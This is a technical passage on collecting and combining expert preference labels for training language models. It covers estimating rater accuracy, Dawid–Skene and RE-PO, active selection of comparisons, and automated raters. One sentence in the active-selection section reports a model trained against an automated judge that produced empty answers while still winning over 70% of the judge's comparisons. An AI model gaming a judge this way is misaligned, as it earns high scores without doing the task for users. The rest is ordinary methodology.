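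Experts who are right 7%, 15% and 27% of the time would produce the same agreement rates, because reversing every verdict leaves those rates unchanged. Ruling this out requires assuming that at least one expert does better than chance. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves a more general result for raters whose error rates depend on which answer is right, and that result also requires this assumption.

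Sampling error in the agreement rates can produce impossible accuracy estimates. If the second and third experts had agreed on 61 of 100 comparisons instead of 66, a difference well within sampling error, the first expert's estimated accuracy would have been 102%. In the example, any two experts share only about 20 comparisons, ten from the pilot and ten from the held-out set, so each pairwise agreement rate has a standard error of about 10 points. Estimates this imprecise might reveal an expert who is close to guessing, but they cannot rank five competent ones.

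### When experts share their mistakes

Suppose three experts trained at the same hospital and learned the same outdated guideline, which leads all of them to the wrong answer on 20% of comparisons. On the rest, each is right 85% of the time, independently of the others, so each is right 68% of the time overall. But any two of them agree on about 80% of comparisons, partly because they share the guideline's errors. From that 80%, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 88% for each expert. The team would then expect a majority vote of the three to be right 96% of the time, but it would be right only 75% of the time.

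This would not be visible in the verdicts, because three good and independent experts could produce the same pattern. Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. If the two tests err independently, the new test looks worse than it is. Earlier work reviewed in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) found that the new test can look better than it is when the errors are correlated.

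Adding more experts of the same kind helps less and less. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.3, the average of five carries about as much information as 2.3 independent experts:

$$\frac{5}{1 + 4 \times 0.3} \approx 2.3$$

Even a hundred such experts would provide only as much information as 3.3 independent ones. Weighting their judgments more carefully may not overcome this limit. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) cites research on panels of language models in which correlation between the judges limited the panel's gains under any rule for combining their judgments.

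The remedy has to come from outside the pool. The team could use cases with known outcomes for two or three of the ten pilot comparisons, or recruit one expert who trained somewhere else.

### Dawid–Skene estimation

If the team knew the right answers, it could score the experts, and if it knew how reliable the experts were, it could weigh their votes and work out the right answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that starts with neither and estimates both by going back and forth:

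1. Take the majority verdict on each comparison as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each expert's accuracy as the share of their verdicts that match the guess.
3. Use these accuracies to calculate, for each comparison, the probability that A is the better answer.
4. Estimate the accuracies again, counting each comparison in proportion to its probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

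In the third step, each verdict multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred answer by $p/(1-p)$. The three experts from before have accuracies of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.73. If the best one prefers A and the other two prefer B, the best expert's verdict multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 14. The other two multiply the odds in favour of B by 5.5 and 2.7, or 15 together. A therefore has a 48% chance of being the better answer, whereas a majority vote would have recorded a win for B.

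The full method gives each rater a table of error rates, one for each true label. This is useful for questions like "does this answer contain a major error?", where one expert may miss real errors and another may flag harmless points. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that also accounts for item difficulty. GLAD makes the chance of a correct verdict a logistic function of the rater's ability multiplied by the item's easiness, so even the best rater can only guess on an extremely hard item.

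*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid–Skene with majority voting on simulated annotators, five of them expert and seven mediocre. With three labels for each of 1,500 items, majority voting recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene 88.7%. In another version of the simulation, where the annotators' errors depended on the true label, Dawid–Skene's advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 percentage points. But three labels per item means 4,500 judgments, which would take 1,125 expert hours at 15 minutes each.

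Projects with fewer raters or less history have to add information from elsewhere. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran Dawid–Skene with only two raters, both language models, and anchored it with 400 human labels. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, started with a strong assumption that its in-house experts were reliable, worth 50 imaginary verdicts per expert. That assumption would outweigh the example's data. If it put an expert's accuracy at 85% and the expert matched the consensus on 14 of 20 real comparisons, the estimate would fall only to 81%.

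The method also assumes that the raters judge independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three language models as raters, two of which share much of their training data. A method that assumes independence counts the agreement between those two as two separate pieces of evidence and picks the wrong label, even when it is given each rater's true accuracy.

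### RE-PO and weights for individual raters

Dawid–Skene has nothing to compare when each comparison gets only one verdict. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get round this by using the model in training as the second opinion. Let $\eta$ be the current estimate of a rater's reliability and $m$ the model's current probability that the answer the rater chose really is the better one. The probability that the verdict is correct is then

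$$w = \frac{m\,\eta}{m\,\eta + (1-m)(1-\eta)}$$

The model trains on the rater's verdict with weight $w$ and on the opposite verdict with weight $1-w$. The rater's new reliability is the average $w$ over all their verdicts, and the cycle repeats.

In RE-PO, a verdict from a rater with a reliability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9 if the model gives that verdict a 50% chance, but only 0.32 if the model gives it a 5% chance. A verdict's influence on the model depends on the gap between its target and the model's current probability. For the verdict with a 5% chance, this gap is 0.95 in ordinary DPO, where the target is 1, and 0.27 in RE-PO, where the target is the weight. RE-PO therefore takes the most influence away from the verdicts the model rates least likely, which are the ones that would change it most in ordinary DPO.

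This is what a team wants when such verdicts are mistakes. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for a single number, but the label favoured an answer that went on to invent and solve a series of unrelated tasks. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that the label was correct.

The researchers also trained on MultiPref, a dataset with verdicts from 227 identified people. They measured the length-controlled win rate, which is how often an automated judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, after adjusting for length. Compared with plain DPO, RE-PO raised this rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. The gains were similar in size with a second automated judge.

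A pool of 227 raters probably includes some careless ones, and the rest provide plenty of evidence about what a sensible verdict looks like, but a pool of five screened experts may have nobody to weed out. RE-PO also measures a rater's reliability by how closely their labels match the model's own preferences. The proof that it finds the true reliabilities assumes that the model's probabilities are already correct, and Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to give too much weight to wrong labels. Experts are hired because the model lacks their knowledge. If the model can't recognize an incorrect dose, the one expert who can will look unreliable.

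RE-PO's results also depend on its settings. On a different dataset, Mistral-7B gained 7 points over plain DPO when the researchers started every reliability at 0.9, but only 2 to 3 points when they started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. A small project has few verdicts to spare for tuning this value. Label smoothing, which treats every verdict as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in two of eight comparisons on length-controlled win rate.

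*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) tested reliability estimation in a small Pac-Man-like game with simulated trainers. Agents that estimated the trainers' reliability did well whatever its true value, while agents that assumed a wrong value did badly. Agents given the correct value from the start did best. For the example team, a sensible default is to give all five experts the same reliability, around 0.8, based on their overall agreement. The team can weight experts individually once there is strong evidence that one is much worse than the rest.

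### One judgment per comparison or several

The team can use its 400 training judgments to label 400 comparisons once each, or to have three experts judge each of 133 comparisons. When an expert is right with probability $p$, the true preference signal in each verdict is scaled down by a factor of $2p-1$, while the random variation between verdicts stays about the same. For detecting a given effect, $n$ noisy verdicts are therefore equivalent to about $n(2p-1)^2$ error-free ones. For experts who are right 82% of the time, the options compare as follows.

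| Verdicts per comparison | Comparisons | Accuracy of the label | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 82% | 168 |
| 3, majority vote | 133 | 92% | 93 |
| 5, majority vote | 80 | 96% | 67 |

Collecting a single judgment on each comparison is much better in the example, and would still be better with less reliable experts. Three verdicts on one comparison are worth $(3-\kappa)^2/12$ times as much as three verdicts on separate comparisons, where $\kappa = (2p-1)^2$ as before. This ratio is 55% in the example and approaches its upper limit of 75% for experts who are barely better than chance.

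The calculation assumes that experts err independently and at random, with the same probability on every comparison. It also assumes that new comparisons are free and as informative as the old ones, and that each verdict takes the same time. These assumptions may not hold for real data. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), which trained models to find objects in images including chest X-rays, concluded that repeated labels did not always bring a significant advantage but could help when the budget was tight.

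Repeated judgments are also clearly worthwhile in a test set, where label errors distort the measured accuracy. If single verdicts are right 82% of the time, a perfect model would score only 82%, and a model that is right 70% of the time would score 63%. When two experts agree, their shared verdict is right about 96% of the time, which is a good reason to have two experts judge every held-out comparison. The 29 comparisons on which they disagree should stay in the set, because without them the test would cover mostly easy cases. A third expert could judge them in a little over seven hours.

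Repeat ratings also make sense when prompts are scarce. A hospital that can release only 130 patient files may learn more from a second expert's rating on each than from a fourth or fifth pair of answers to the same prompt. A second expert should also check judgments that could cause serious harm if wrong, such as one that would teach the model that a dangerous dose is acceptable.

For training, the team collects 400 comparisons, each judged by one expert, with 80 per expert. It assigns the comparisons at random within the experts' specialties. Otherwise it could not tell whether an expert's verdicts differ from the others' because of the expert or because of the cases.

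### Error, ambiguity and real differences of view

Disagreement does not always mean that somebody is wrong, although the discussion so far has treated it that way. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by lapses or unclear guidelines, which a project should fix, from disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experience, which it should record and study. Unclear guidelines should be a separate category from lapses because they need a different fix.

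An error is a verdict that the expert would take back on a second look. Ambiguity leads experts to answer different questions, for example when the prompt doesn't show whether the reader is a doctor or a patient. A real difference of view remains after both a second look and a clearer question. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) catalogued the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets, and few of the common ones are mistakes. Annotators often differed over how to organize an answer, personal taste, which users an answer should serve, and whether and how a model should refuse.

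Repeated comparisons give a rough idea of how much disagreement is settled. Suppose the example's experts give the same verdict 85% of the time when they see a comparison again (an invented figure). If they all held the same views and differed only through random slips, they would also agree with each other 85% of the time. They agree only 71% of the time. Let $s$ be the self-consistency and $v$ the share of comparisons on which two experts have the same settled view. Then

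$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2v - 1)\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which gives $v = 0.8$. On about one comparison in five, two experts would keep disagreeing however carefully they worked. The figure includes ambiguity as well as differences of view, so the team still has to read the experts' reasons. If experts remember their earlier verdicts, $s$ will be too high, and so will the estimate of settled disagreement.

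The reasons experts give are not a complete guide to their judgments either. Lin and colleagues adjusted an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate each of nine experts, three from language-processing research and six from the IT industry, who had scored business proposals that a system generated from patents. Giving the model an expert's written criteria as well as their professional background made it less accurate for seven of the nine. This may be because much expert judgment is tacit, or because the experts wrote their criteria after scoring and may have described rules they hadn't quite followed.

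The model's success also depended on the criterion. It matched the experts' exact scores about 36% of the time on technical validity, 34% on market size and 33% on specificity, but less than 10% of the time on competitive advantage, need for the product and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues conclude that judgments are easier to learn when the evidence is in the text than when they depend on outside knowledge or values. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because the paper elsewhere calls it subjective. The study also used only one model and one task, and a weak model could fail on criteria that experts score consistently. Still, the result is a reason to measure agreement separately for each criterion, since an overall figure of 71% could combine near-unanimity about facts with an even split about tone.

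Dawid–Skene and RE-PO both assume that every comparison has one right answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that Dawid–Skene is therefore suitable when disagreement comes from error, but not when a team wants to preserve the disagreement. Neither method can distinguish an expert with a legitimate minority view from a careless one.

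### Whose preferences a pool of five represents

The case for averaging the experts' judgments is partly practical. A model has to give each patient an answer, and a project with 80 training judgments per expert can hardly train five separate models. Averaging also reduces the effect of any one expert's quirks. And because experts contradict even themselves, some of their apparent disagreement is just noise.

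By contrast, Lin and colleagues argue that experts can apply different but reasonable standards, and that a system should represent several expert views and show its uncertainty instead of imitating one supposedly correct expert. A majority can also outvote a minority with relevant knowledge. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, observe that a single reward model for all raters favours the dominant group. An earlier remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a reward model for each group and then improves the policy for whichever group it serves worst. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this remedy on film reviews, with a simulated majority that liked positive reviews and a simulated minority that liked concise ones. It served the two groups roughly equally only when the minority share reached about 20%.

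One expert in a pool of five is exactly 20% of the raters but supplies only 80 verdicts, while simulated raters can supply as many as a researcher wants. Mukherjee and colleagues' own method uses the pooled data to learn the features that matter to everyone, and uses each group's verdicts only to learn how that group weighs them. This should suit small pools better, though the evidence so far comes from groups much larger than one person.

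The rule for combining experts' judgments can greatly change the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of automated raters in medicine, describes a study in which an automated rater agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

Five experts may not represent their profession, however well their judgments are combined. Suppose 30% of a profession prefers a more cautious style of treatment. If a team picks five members at random, there is a 17% chance that none of them belongs to this group and a 16% chance that at least three do. So about one pool in three would either leave out the cautious view or make it the majority view. Most teams instead hire people they know, often from one institution or country, and outsiders may then disagree with them. In *ClinicalBench*, external raters found defects in 61% to 64% of the reference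 answers used to grade systems.

For the example team, averaging the experts' verdicts is right for errors but not for real differences of view, which the team has to settle before training starts. Where both views are acceptable, the model could learn to present both. If the team has recorded who gave each verdict, it can train on four experts' verdicts and test how well the model predicts the fifth's. The team's documentation should describe the five experts' specialties, training and country, because the model will have learned those five people's preferences, not their profession's.

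## Choosing which comparisons the experts judge

The example team will use its 400 training judgments on 400 different comparisons. It can easily generate far more, since a thousand prompts with six candidate answers each give 15,000 pairs, so the experts would judge fewer than 3% of them. The simplest way to choose the 400 is at random. Active selection instead uses a model's current estimates to find the comparisons whose verdicts should improve the model most. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether this works better than random choice, and the reasons for the conflict matter for a team with only 400 judgments.

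### The selection loop

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, repeat five steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

1. Generate several candidate answers to each prompt.
2. Predict a score for every answer and estimate how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Choose one pair of answers per prompt, following a fixed rule.
4. Have a rater judge the chosen pairs.
5. Refit the scoring model on the verdicts collected so far.

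In the second step, they train 20 small networks on top of one language model, whose weights stay frozen. Each network starts from different random weights and outputs a score. The average of the 20 scores is the prediction, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty. On answers unlike any that raters have judged, the networks tend to give different scores. A penalty keeps each network near its starting weights, because otherwise all 20 could converge on the same solution and the measured uncertainty would disappear.

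This measure can miss scoring errors that matter for expert work, because all 20 networks receive the same description of an answer from the frozen language model. If that description is the same for a correct dose and an incorrect one, the networks can agree closely on a wrong score.

The first few batches are also hard to choose. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues described earlier, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly improved on chance, so their predictions would be little help in choosing comparisons. Melikidze and colleagues avoided this cold start by using an existing reward model, which they kept frozen. An expert team could do the same, but that model would have learned general preferences rather than those of the five experts.

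### The information in one comparison

Statisticians can calculate how much a verdict will reveal before anyone gives it. Suppose an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, $r = \theta^\top \phi(x, y)$. The features $\phi$ could be qualities such as completeness and caution, or numbers taken from inside a language model. The weights $\theta$ are what the team wants to learn. Let $z = \phi(x, A) - \phi(x, B)$ be the difference between the two answers' features. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

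$$p = P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$$

Let $v$ be 1 if the expert prefers A and 0 if the expert prefers B. The log-likelihood of the verdict is $v \log p + (1-v)\log(1-p)$. Its first derivative with respect to $\theta$ simplifies to $(v-p)\,z$, and its second derivative is $-p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. Reversing the sign gives the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a verdict narrows the range of plausible weights:

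$$I(z) = p(1-p)\, z z^\top$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the two answers are evenly matched. It falls to 0.09 when one has a 90% chance of winning and to 0.01 at 99%, because an expected verdict changes little. This seems to suggest that experts should judge the most evenly matched pairs available.

But the information also depends on $z$. If two answers are evenly matched because they are nearly identical, $z$ is close to zero and the verdict gives almost no information. If they are evenly matched because one is much more complete and the other much more cautious, $z$ is large and the verdict helps show how experts trade completeness against caution.

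If answers differ in only one feature and the team can choose the size of the difference, a comparison is most informative when the scores are 2.4 points apart. At that gap, $z^2 p(1-p)$ peaks and the better answer has a 92% chance of winning. A pair half a point apart provides less than a seventh as much information.

With many features, the team also has to avoid asking about the same one repeatedly. D-optimal design handles this by adding up the information matrices of all the comparisons into one matrix $M$ and choosing the comparisons that make its determinant as large as possible. The volume of the confidence region around the estimated weights is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det M}$, so a larger determinant leaves less room for error. Adding one more comparison multiplies the determinant by

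$$1 + p(1-p)\, z^\top M^{-1} z$$

where $z^\top M^{-1} z$ is the variance of the predicted score gap. The best next comparison therefore combines an unpredictable verdict with a poorly known gap.

Suppose the experts have judged ten comparisons. In eight, the answers differed by one unit of completeness and were equally likely to win. In the other two, they differed by one unit of caution, and one answer had a 90% chance of winning. The diagonal entries of $M$ are then $8 \times 0.25 = 2$ for completeness and $2 \times 0.09 = 0.18$ for caution. Another completeness comparison multiplies the determinant by 1.125, while another caution comparison multiplies it by 1.5. The caution comparison is the better choice, even though its verdict is much easier to predict, because the experts have judged only two comparisons that show how much caution matters to them.

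The calculation uses $p$, which depends on the weights the team is trying to learn, so the team has to re-estimate $p$ after each batch. Language models also have far more than two features. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient of the policy's implicit reward as the features. This gradient is the direction in which training on an answer would push the model's weights. The method compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers and chooses the pair with the largest $z^\top M^{-1} z$, leaving out the factor $p(1-p)$. Four hundred comparisons can cover at most 400 of those 8,192 dimensions, so in practice the method mainly favours pairs unlike the ones already chosen.

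### Uncertain pairs, Thompson sampling and large gaps

Different selection rules can choose very different pairs from the same predictions. Suppose a prompt has four candidate answers with these invented scores and standard deviations:

| Answer | Predicted score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| D | −1.5 | 0.4 |

The most uncertain pair can mean either the pair whose predicted result is closest to 50% or the pair with the widest range of plausible winning chances. The first definition selects A and B, because A has a 55% chance of winning, but the model's estimates for both are already fairly precise. InfoMax, one of the rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested, uses the second definition and selects B and C. Within one standard deviation either way, B's chance of beating C ranges from 45% to 94%.

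Thompson sampling finds the best of several options while still learning about them. It draws a random score for each answer from that answer's plausible range and picks the answer with the highest score. The version for comparisons does this twice, repeating the second draw until it picks a different answer. Here it picks A and B, since C's range never rises above A's. This makes sense for a team that wants to find the best answer, but the rater then compares two good answers that may hardly differ.

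Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules that select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest-scoring answer from one random draw and the lowest-scoring from another, which usually gives A and D. DeltaUCB uses no random draws and picks the pair with the largest gap when one answer is set at the top of its range and the other at the bottom, which here is also A and D. Under the current estimates, A has a 97% chance of beating D, so the factor $p(1-p)$ is only 0.03.

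### Experiments with active selection

The gap rules did very well in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Melikidze and colleagues generated answers to about 60,000 prompts using 30 open-weight models, each with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, and a large language model judged the chosen pairs. They used the pairs from each rule to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, and separately to train a reward model. The first two result columns in the table give gains over the starting model in percentage points. The first averages four benchmarks for mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. The second is for RewardBench 2, which tests how well a reward model identifies better answers. The judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and the last column gives the difference between the two scores in a pair.

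| Selection rule | Gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Average quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 | 0.96 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 | 0.51 |
| Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 | 0.27 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 | 2.59 |
| Fixed pairing of a large and a small model | 13.7 | 10.0 | 1.63 |

After DPO, the gap rules gained more than twice as much as random selection, while InfoMax and Thompson sampling gained less. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the gap rules outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs. This result is the basis for the claim that active selection can match other methods with a sixth of the data. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

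The reward-model gains are also less certain than they appear in the table. When the researchers repeated the process with five random seeds, DRTS averaged 27.7 points on RewardBench 2 and DeltaUCB 28.2, about the same as the single run with random selection. After DPO, DRTS still averaged 11.4 points and DeltaUCB 10.1. The researchers had tuned the settings of the active rules on these outcomes (random selection has no such settings), which may explain why the repeated runs scored lower than the original ones.

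The table's last row weakens the case for using a gap rule with experts. The method in that row always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and treats the larger model's answer as better. It needs no judgments, yet it produced the largest gain after DPO. Much of the benefit of large gaps in these experiments may therefore come from contrasts that a team can get for free. It isn't worth paying an expert $62.50 to spend 15 minutes confirming that the much larger model's answer is better.

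In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the policy generates new candidate answers as training proceeds. Their selection rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable, then, from those prompts, takes the answer pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implicit reward. They measured how often an automated judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

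Across 27 combinations of task, model and judge, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but random selection had the higher average in all six combinations with judges from the GPT-5 family. Active selection also took 20 times as long, with each cycle of selection and training lasting 181 seconds instead of 9.

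Active selection sometimes prevented a serious failure. In harmlessness training, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's general benchmark scores by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection lowered them by almost nothing. Each average covers only three runs, so one collapsed run can produce a loss of that size. Active selection also didn't always prevent such losses. On another dataset, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with both methods, and a Llama model lost 9.4 points only with active selection.

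### Why the results conflict

An obvious possible explanation is the variety of candidate answers. Melikidze and colleagues could choose among answers from 30 very different models, while Oh and colleagues drew all candidates for a prompt from a single policy, so there may have been few large differences to find. A follow-up test in *ActiveUltraFeedback* supports this explanation. DRTS gained 11.2 points with all 30 models, 1.7 with only the 15 largest, and 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest. This shows that varied answers make better training data. But the researchers didn't repeat random selection with the smaller sets, so it's unclear how much of the advantage over random selection depends on that variety.

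*ActiveDPO* reports higher average rewards than random selection across three models and two tasks, even though it also drew every candidate from the current policy. Candidates from a single policy therefore don't rule out a gain. In each round, Lin and colleagues generated three answers to each of 1,000 prompts and chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. Eight such rounds would use 400 judgments, so this experiment is the closest of these in scale to an expert project. But the preference judgments came from a reward model rather than human raters. The researchers also used that model to score the final answers, on only 100 prompts per task, so a policy that had learned the model's quirks would have scored well too.

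The selection rule may partly explain why the two results differ. Oh and colleagues adapted theirs from a 2024 method for active preference learning. Lin and colleagues tested that method as a baseline and found that it did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2. They suggest that a rule based on the reward gap is useful early in training, when some of the large predicted gaps favor the wrong response and an expert's verdict can correct them, but less useful later, when most of the large gaps are right and the verdicts only confirm them. The preference for large gaps can't be the whole explanation, because DRTS and DeltaUCB also select for them. Unlike Oh and colleagues' rule, DRTS and DeltaUCB take the uncertainty of each score into account and get their scores from a separate reward model.

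DRTS's lead over random selection also depended on the benchmark and the training method. After DPO, more than half of the lead came from AlpacaEval 2, in which an automated judge compares answers. The lead was 8.1 points with DPO, but 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO, two other methods that train directly on pairs. Win rates can be even less trustworthy. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B against one automated judge, all 16 sampled answers were empty after 500 steps, while the win rate against the starting model was above 70%.

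None of these experiments used expert verdicts. For an expert team, the extra computing time is a minor objection. Even if each of the 400 judgments needed its own cycle, the additional 172 seconds per cycle would add up to about 19 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 100 hours of expert time. The lack of improvement over random selection is a more serious objection.

Active selection also ties the data to a particular model. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different example answers, then fine-tuned both on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the best win rate for one version produced the worst for the other. Expert judgments are expensive, so a team will probably want to reuse them when it switches to a newer model. A random sample is less likely to be fitted to the old model's weaknesses.

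### Near-ties in theory and in practice

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for close comparisons, because D-optimal design and the related G-optimal design, which minimizes the largest prediction variance, spend too much effort on gaps whose direction is already clear. A predicted gap of 3 points with a plausible range of 1 to 5 already shows which answer is better, whereas a predicted gap of 0.2 with a plausible range of −0.3 to 0.7 does not, even though that range is much narrower. Their design therefore divides the uncertainty of each predicted gap by the size of the true gap, which an algorithm has to estimate as labels come in. They report that this approach needs fewer labels than existing methods.

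It follows from their goal of correctly predicting the preferred answer in every pair, which gives a trivial difference the same importance as a dangerous error. If two answers are 0.1 points apart, the better one wins 52.5% of the time. Without help from other comparisons, identifying the better answer would take about 1,500 verdicts, nearly four times the whole training budget, and would barely improve the policy.

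Another way to find close comparisons is to borrow the Swiss system from chess tournaments, in which each round pairs players with similar results so far. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) introduces a version called Swiss InfoGain, which pairs items so that $p(1-p)$ is as large as possible. In simulations with 100 items, its estimated scores were closer to the true scores than those from random pairs. It isn't clear that the test was fair, because the paper gives a budget of around 550 comparisons for most methods but elsewhere gives an average of fewer than 2,500 for Swiss InfoGain. At 15 minutes each, 550 comparisons would take 138 expert hours and 2,500 would take 625.

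A tournament also suits fine-tuning poorly, because answers to different prompts don't compete with each other. The team could run a small one among eight answers to a single important prompt. Three rounds of four comparisons would take three expert hours, and each round would have to finish before the next began. That might be worthwhile for choosing a model answer to a common question, but doing the same for 400 prompts would take 1,200 expert hours.

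The simulated raters also followed a simple formula for how often the better item wins. Real experts are noisier on close comparisons, and the type of noise matters. Fisher information already accounts for the randomness in the Bradley–Terry model, so near-ties can be informative even though their verdicts are hard to predict. This remains true when experts make careless slips. If they answer at random 20% of the time, the Fisher information from an evenly matched comparison falls from 0.25 to 0.16, while that from a comparison where one item has a 90% chance of winning falls from 0.09 to 0.035. Easy comparisons lose a larger share of their value because most of their surprising verdicts are now slips.

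Differences of view between experts are more damaging. When one answer is more complete and the other more cautious, the verdict can depend mostly on which expert judges them. The invented repeat ratings in the previous section implied that two experts had different settled views on about one comparison in five, and these comparisons are probably concentrated among the near-ties. A rule that selects near-ties would therefore use many of the experts' judgments on disputes that the team should settle in its instructions. With one verdict per comparison, the model also could not distinguish a dispute from an ordinary close call.

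Raters also declare more ties when the items are closely matched, and the standard losses can't use ties. In the simulations by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, perfectly matched items tied a third of the time. If experts declared ties at that rate, 50 such comparisons would take 12.5 hours and yield about 33 usable verdicts.

The most useful comparisons for experts to judge are probably those where the answers differ in substance and one is likely to win, but only an expert could say which. A statistical model can estimate how much two answers differ and how predictable the verdict is, but it can't easily estimate whether the verdict requires expertise. That is better addressed when deciding whether to send a comparison to experts or to automated raters.

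### Which expert to ask

The same reasoning applies to raters. Zhao and Jun mention a 2024 method that uses D-optimal design to choose comparisons while also modelling each labeler's expertise. If experts err at random, the value of a verdict is proportional to $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is now the expert's accuracy. An expert who is right 93% of the time gives 3.5 times as much information per verdict as one who is right 73% of the time.

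An expert's value for the budget depends on how much information they provide per hour. Suppose one expert takes 10 minutes per judgment and is right 85% of the time, while another takes 20 minutes and is right 90% of the time. The faster expert provides the equivalent of 2.9 error-free verdicts an hour and the slower one 1.9. The team would therefore get more training data from the faster expert, but it should ask the slower one about a case in which a wrong verdict could teach the model something dangerous.

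This kind of selection would be hard to apply in the example. Each expert has agreed to 40 hours, so the team would have to ask for more time to give one expert more work, and it can't transfer another expert's unused hours. The team also has too few shared comparisons to rank its experts. A rule that kept sending work to the apparently best expert would fill the training data with that person's preferences. An early mistake about who is best could reinforce itself, because a model trained mostly on one expert's verdicts would rate that expert as the most reliable.

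The planned random assignment within specialties avoids these problems. The team has good reason to expect a cardiologist to judge cardiology prompts more accurately, and it doesn't need hundreds of judgments to establish this.

### A default for the 400 training judgments

Varied candidate answers have stronger evidence behind them than any particular selection rule, and producing them takes no expert time. The team should start with 400 prompts drawn at random within each specialty, in proportion to how often the model will face them. For each prompt, it can generate six answers, perhaps four from the policy and two from other models of different strengths, then remove near-duplicates and obviously broken answers. Pairs with a clear winner can still be used for training, with labels that don't come from the experts.

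For the first 300 prompts, the team picks one of the remaining pairs at random. This gives the reward model broad training data and the team a large sample chosen without using earlier predictions. These judgments will still be useful if the experts later change their instructions or the team changes models.

The team can use active selection to choose the last 100 comparisons if a rehearsal suggests that it helps. In the rehearsal, an automated rater labels two sets of 400 comparisons, one chosen entirely at random and the other made up of 300 random and 100 actively selected comparisons. The team trains a model on each set, repeats the process with several random seeds, and compares the results on a large set of automated labels. This takes only computing time. It can't prove that active selection would work with experts, whose verdicts vary in ways an automated rater's don't. But if it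 doesn't help even under these easier conditions, the last 100 comparisons should also be random.

If the rehearsal shows a clear gain, the team selects the last 100 comparisons in two batches of 50 and refits the scoring model between them. It can rank candidate pairs by $p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1} z$, updating $M$ after each choice to avoid filling a batch with similar cases. It seems sensible to consider only pairs whose predicted winner has a 60% to 95% chance of being preferred, which leaves out most near-ties and most pairs with an obvious winner. These limits are rough, since a model fitted to 300 verdicts won't estimate the chances precisely. The team should also record which comparisons it selected this way, because the experts' agreement on them will be a poor guide to their agreement on ordinary cases.

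## Testing whether an automated rater can stand in for the experts

The example team will have 400 expert judgments to train on. A language model acting as a rater, called an automated rater or an LLM judge, could judge tens of thousands more comparisons, each for a tiny fraction of the $62.50 that an expert's verdict costs. Its labels are useful only if they closely match the experts' verdicts and its mistakes are the kind that training can tolerate. The team can test both conditions, and some of that testing requires no expert time.

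### How a language model produces a preference label

The prompt contains the question, the two answers, whatever background the experts saw, and an instruction to say which answer is better. The team can simply record the reply, "A" or "B". It can also look up the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next word, and use them as a graded label. If the label gives answer A a probability of $q$, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

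$$-q \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

With $q = 1$, this is the loss for an ordinary human verdict. With $q = 0.6$, the loss is lowest when A scores 0.4 points more than B, so the reward model learns only a small difference from a label near 0.5.

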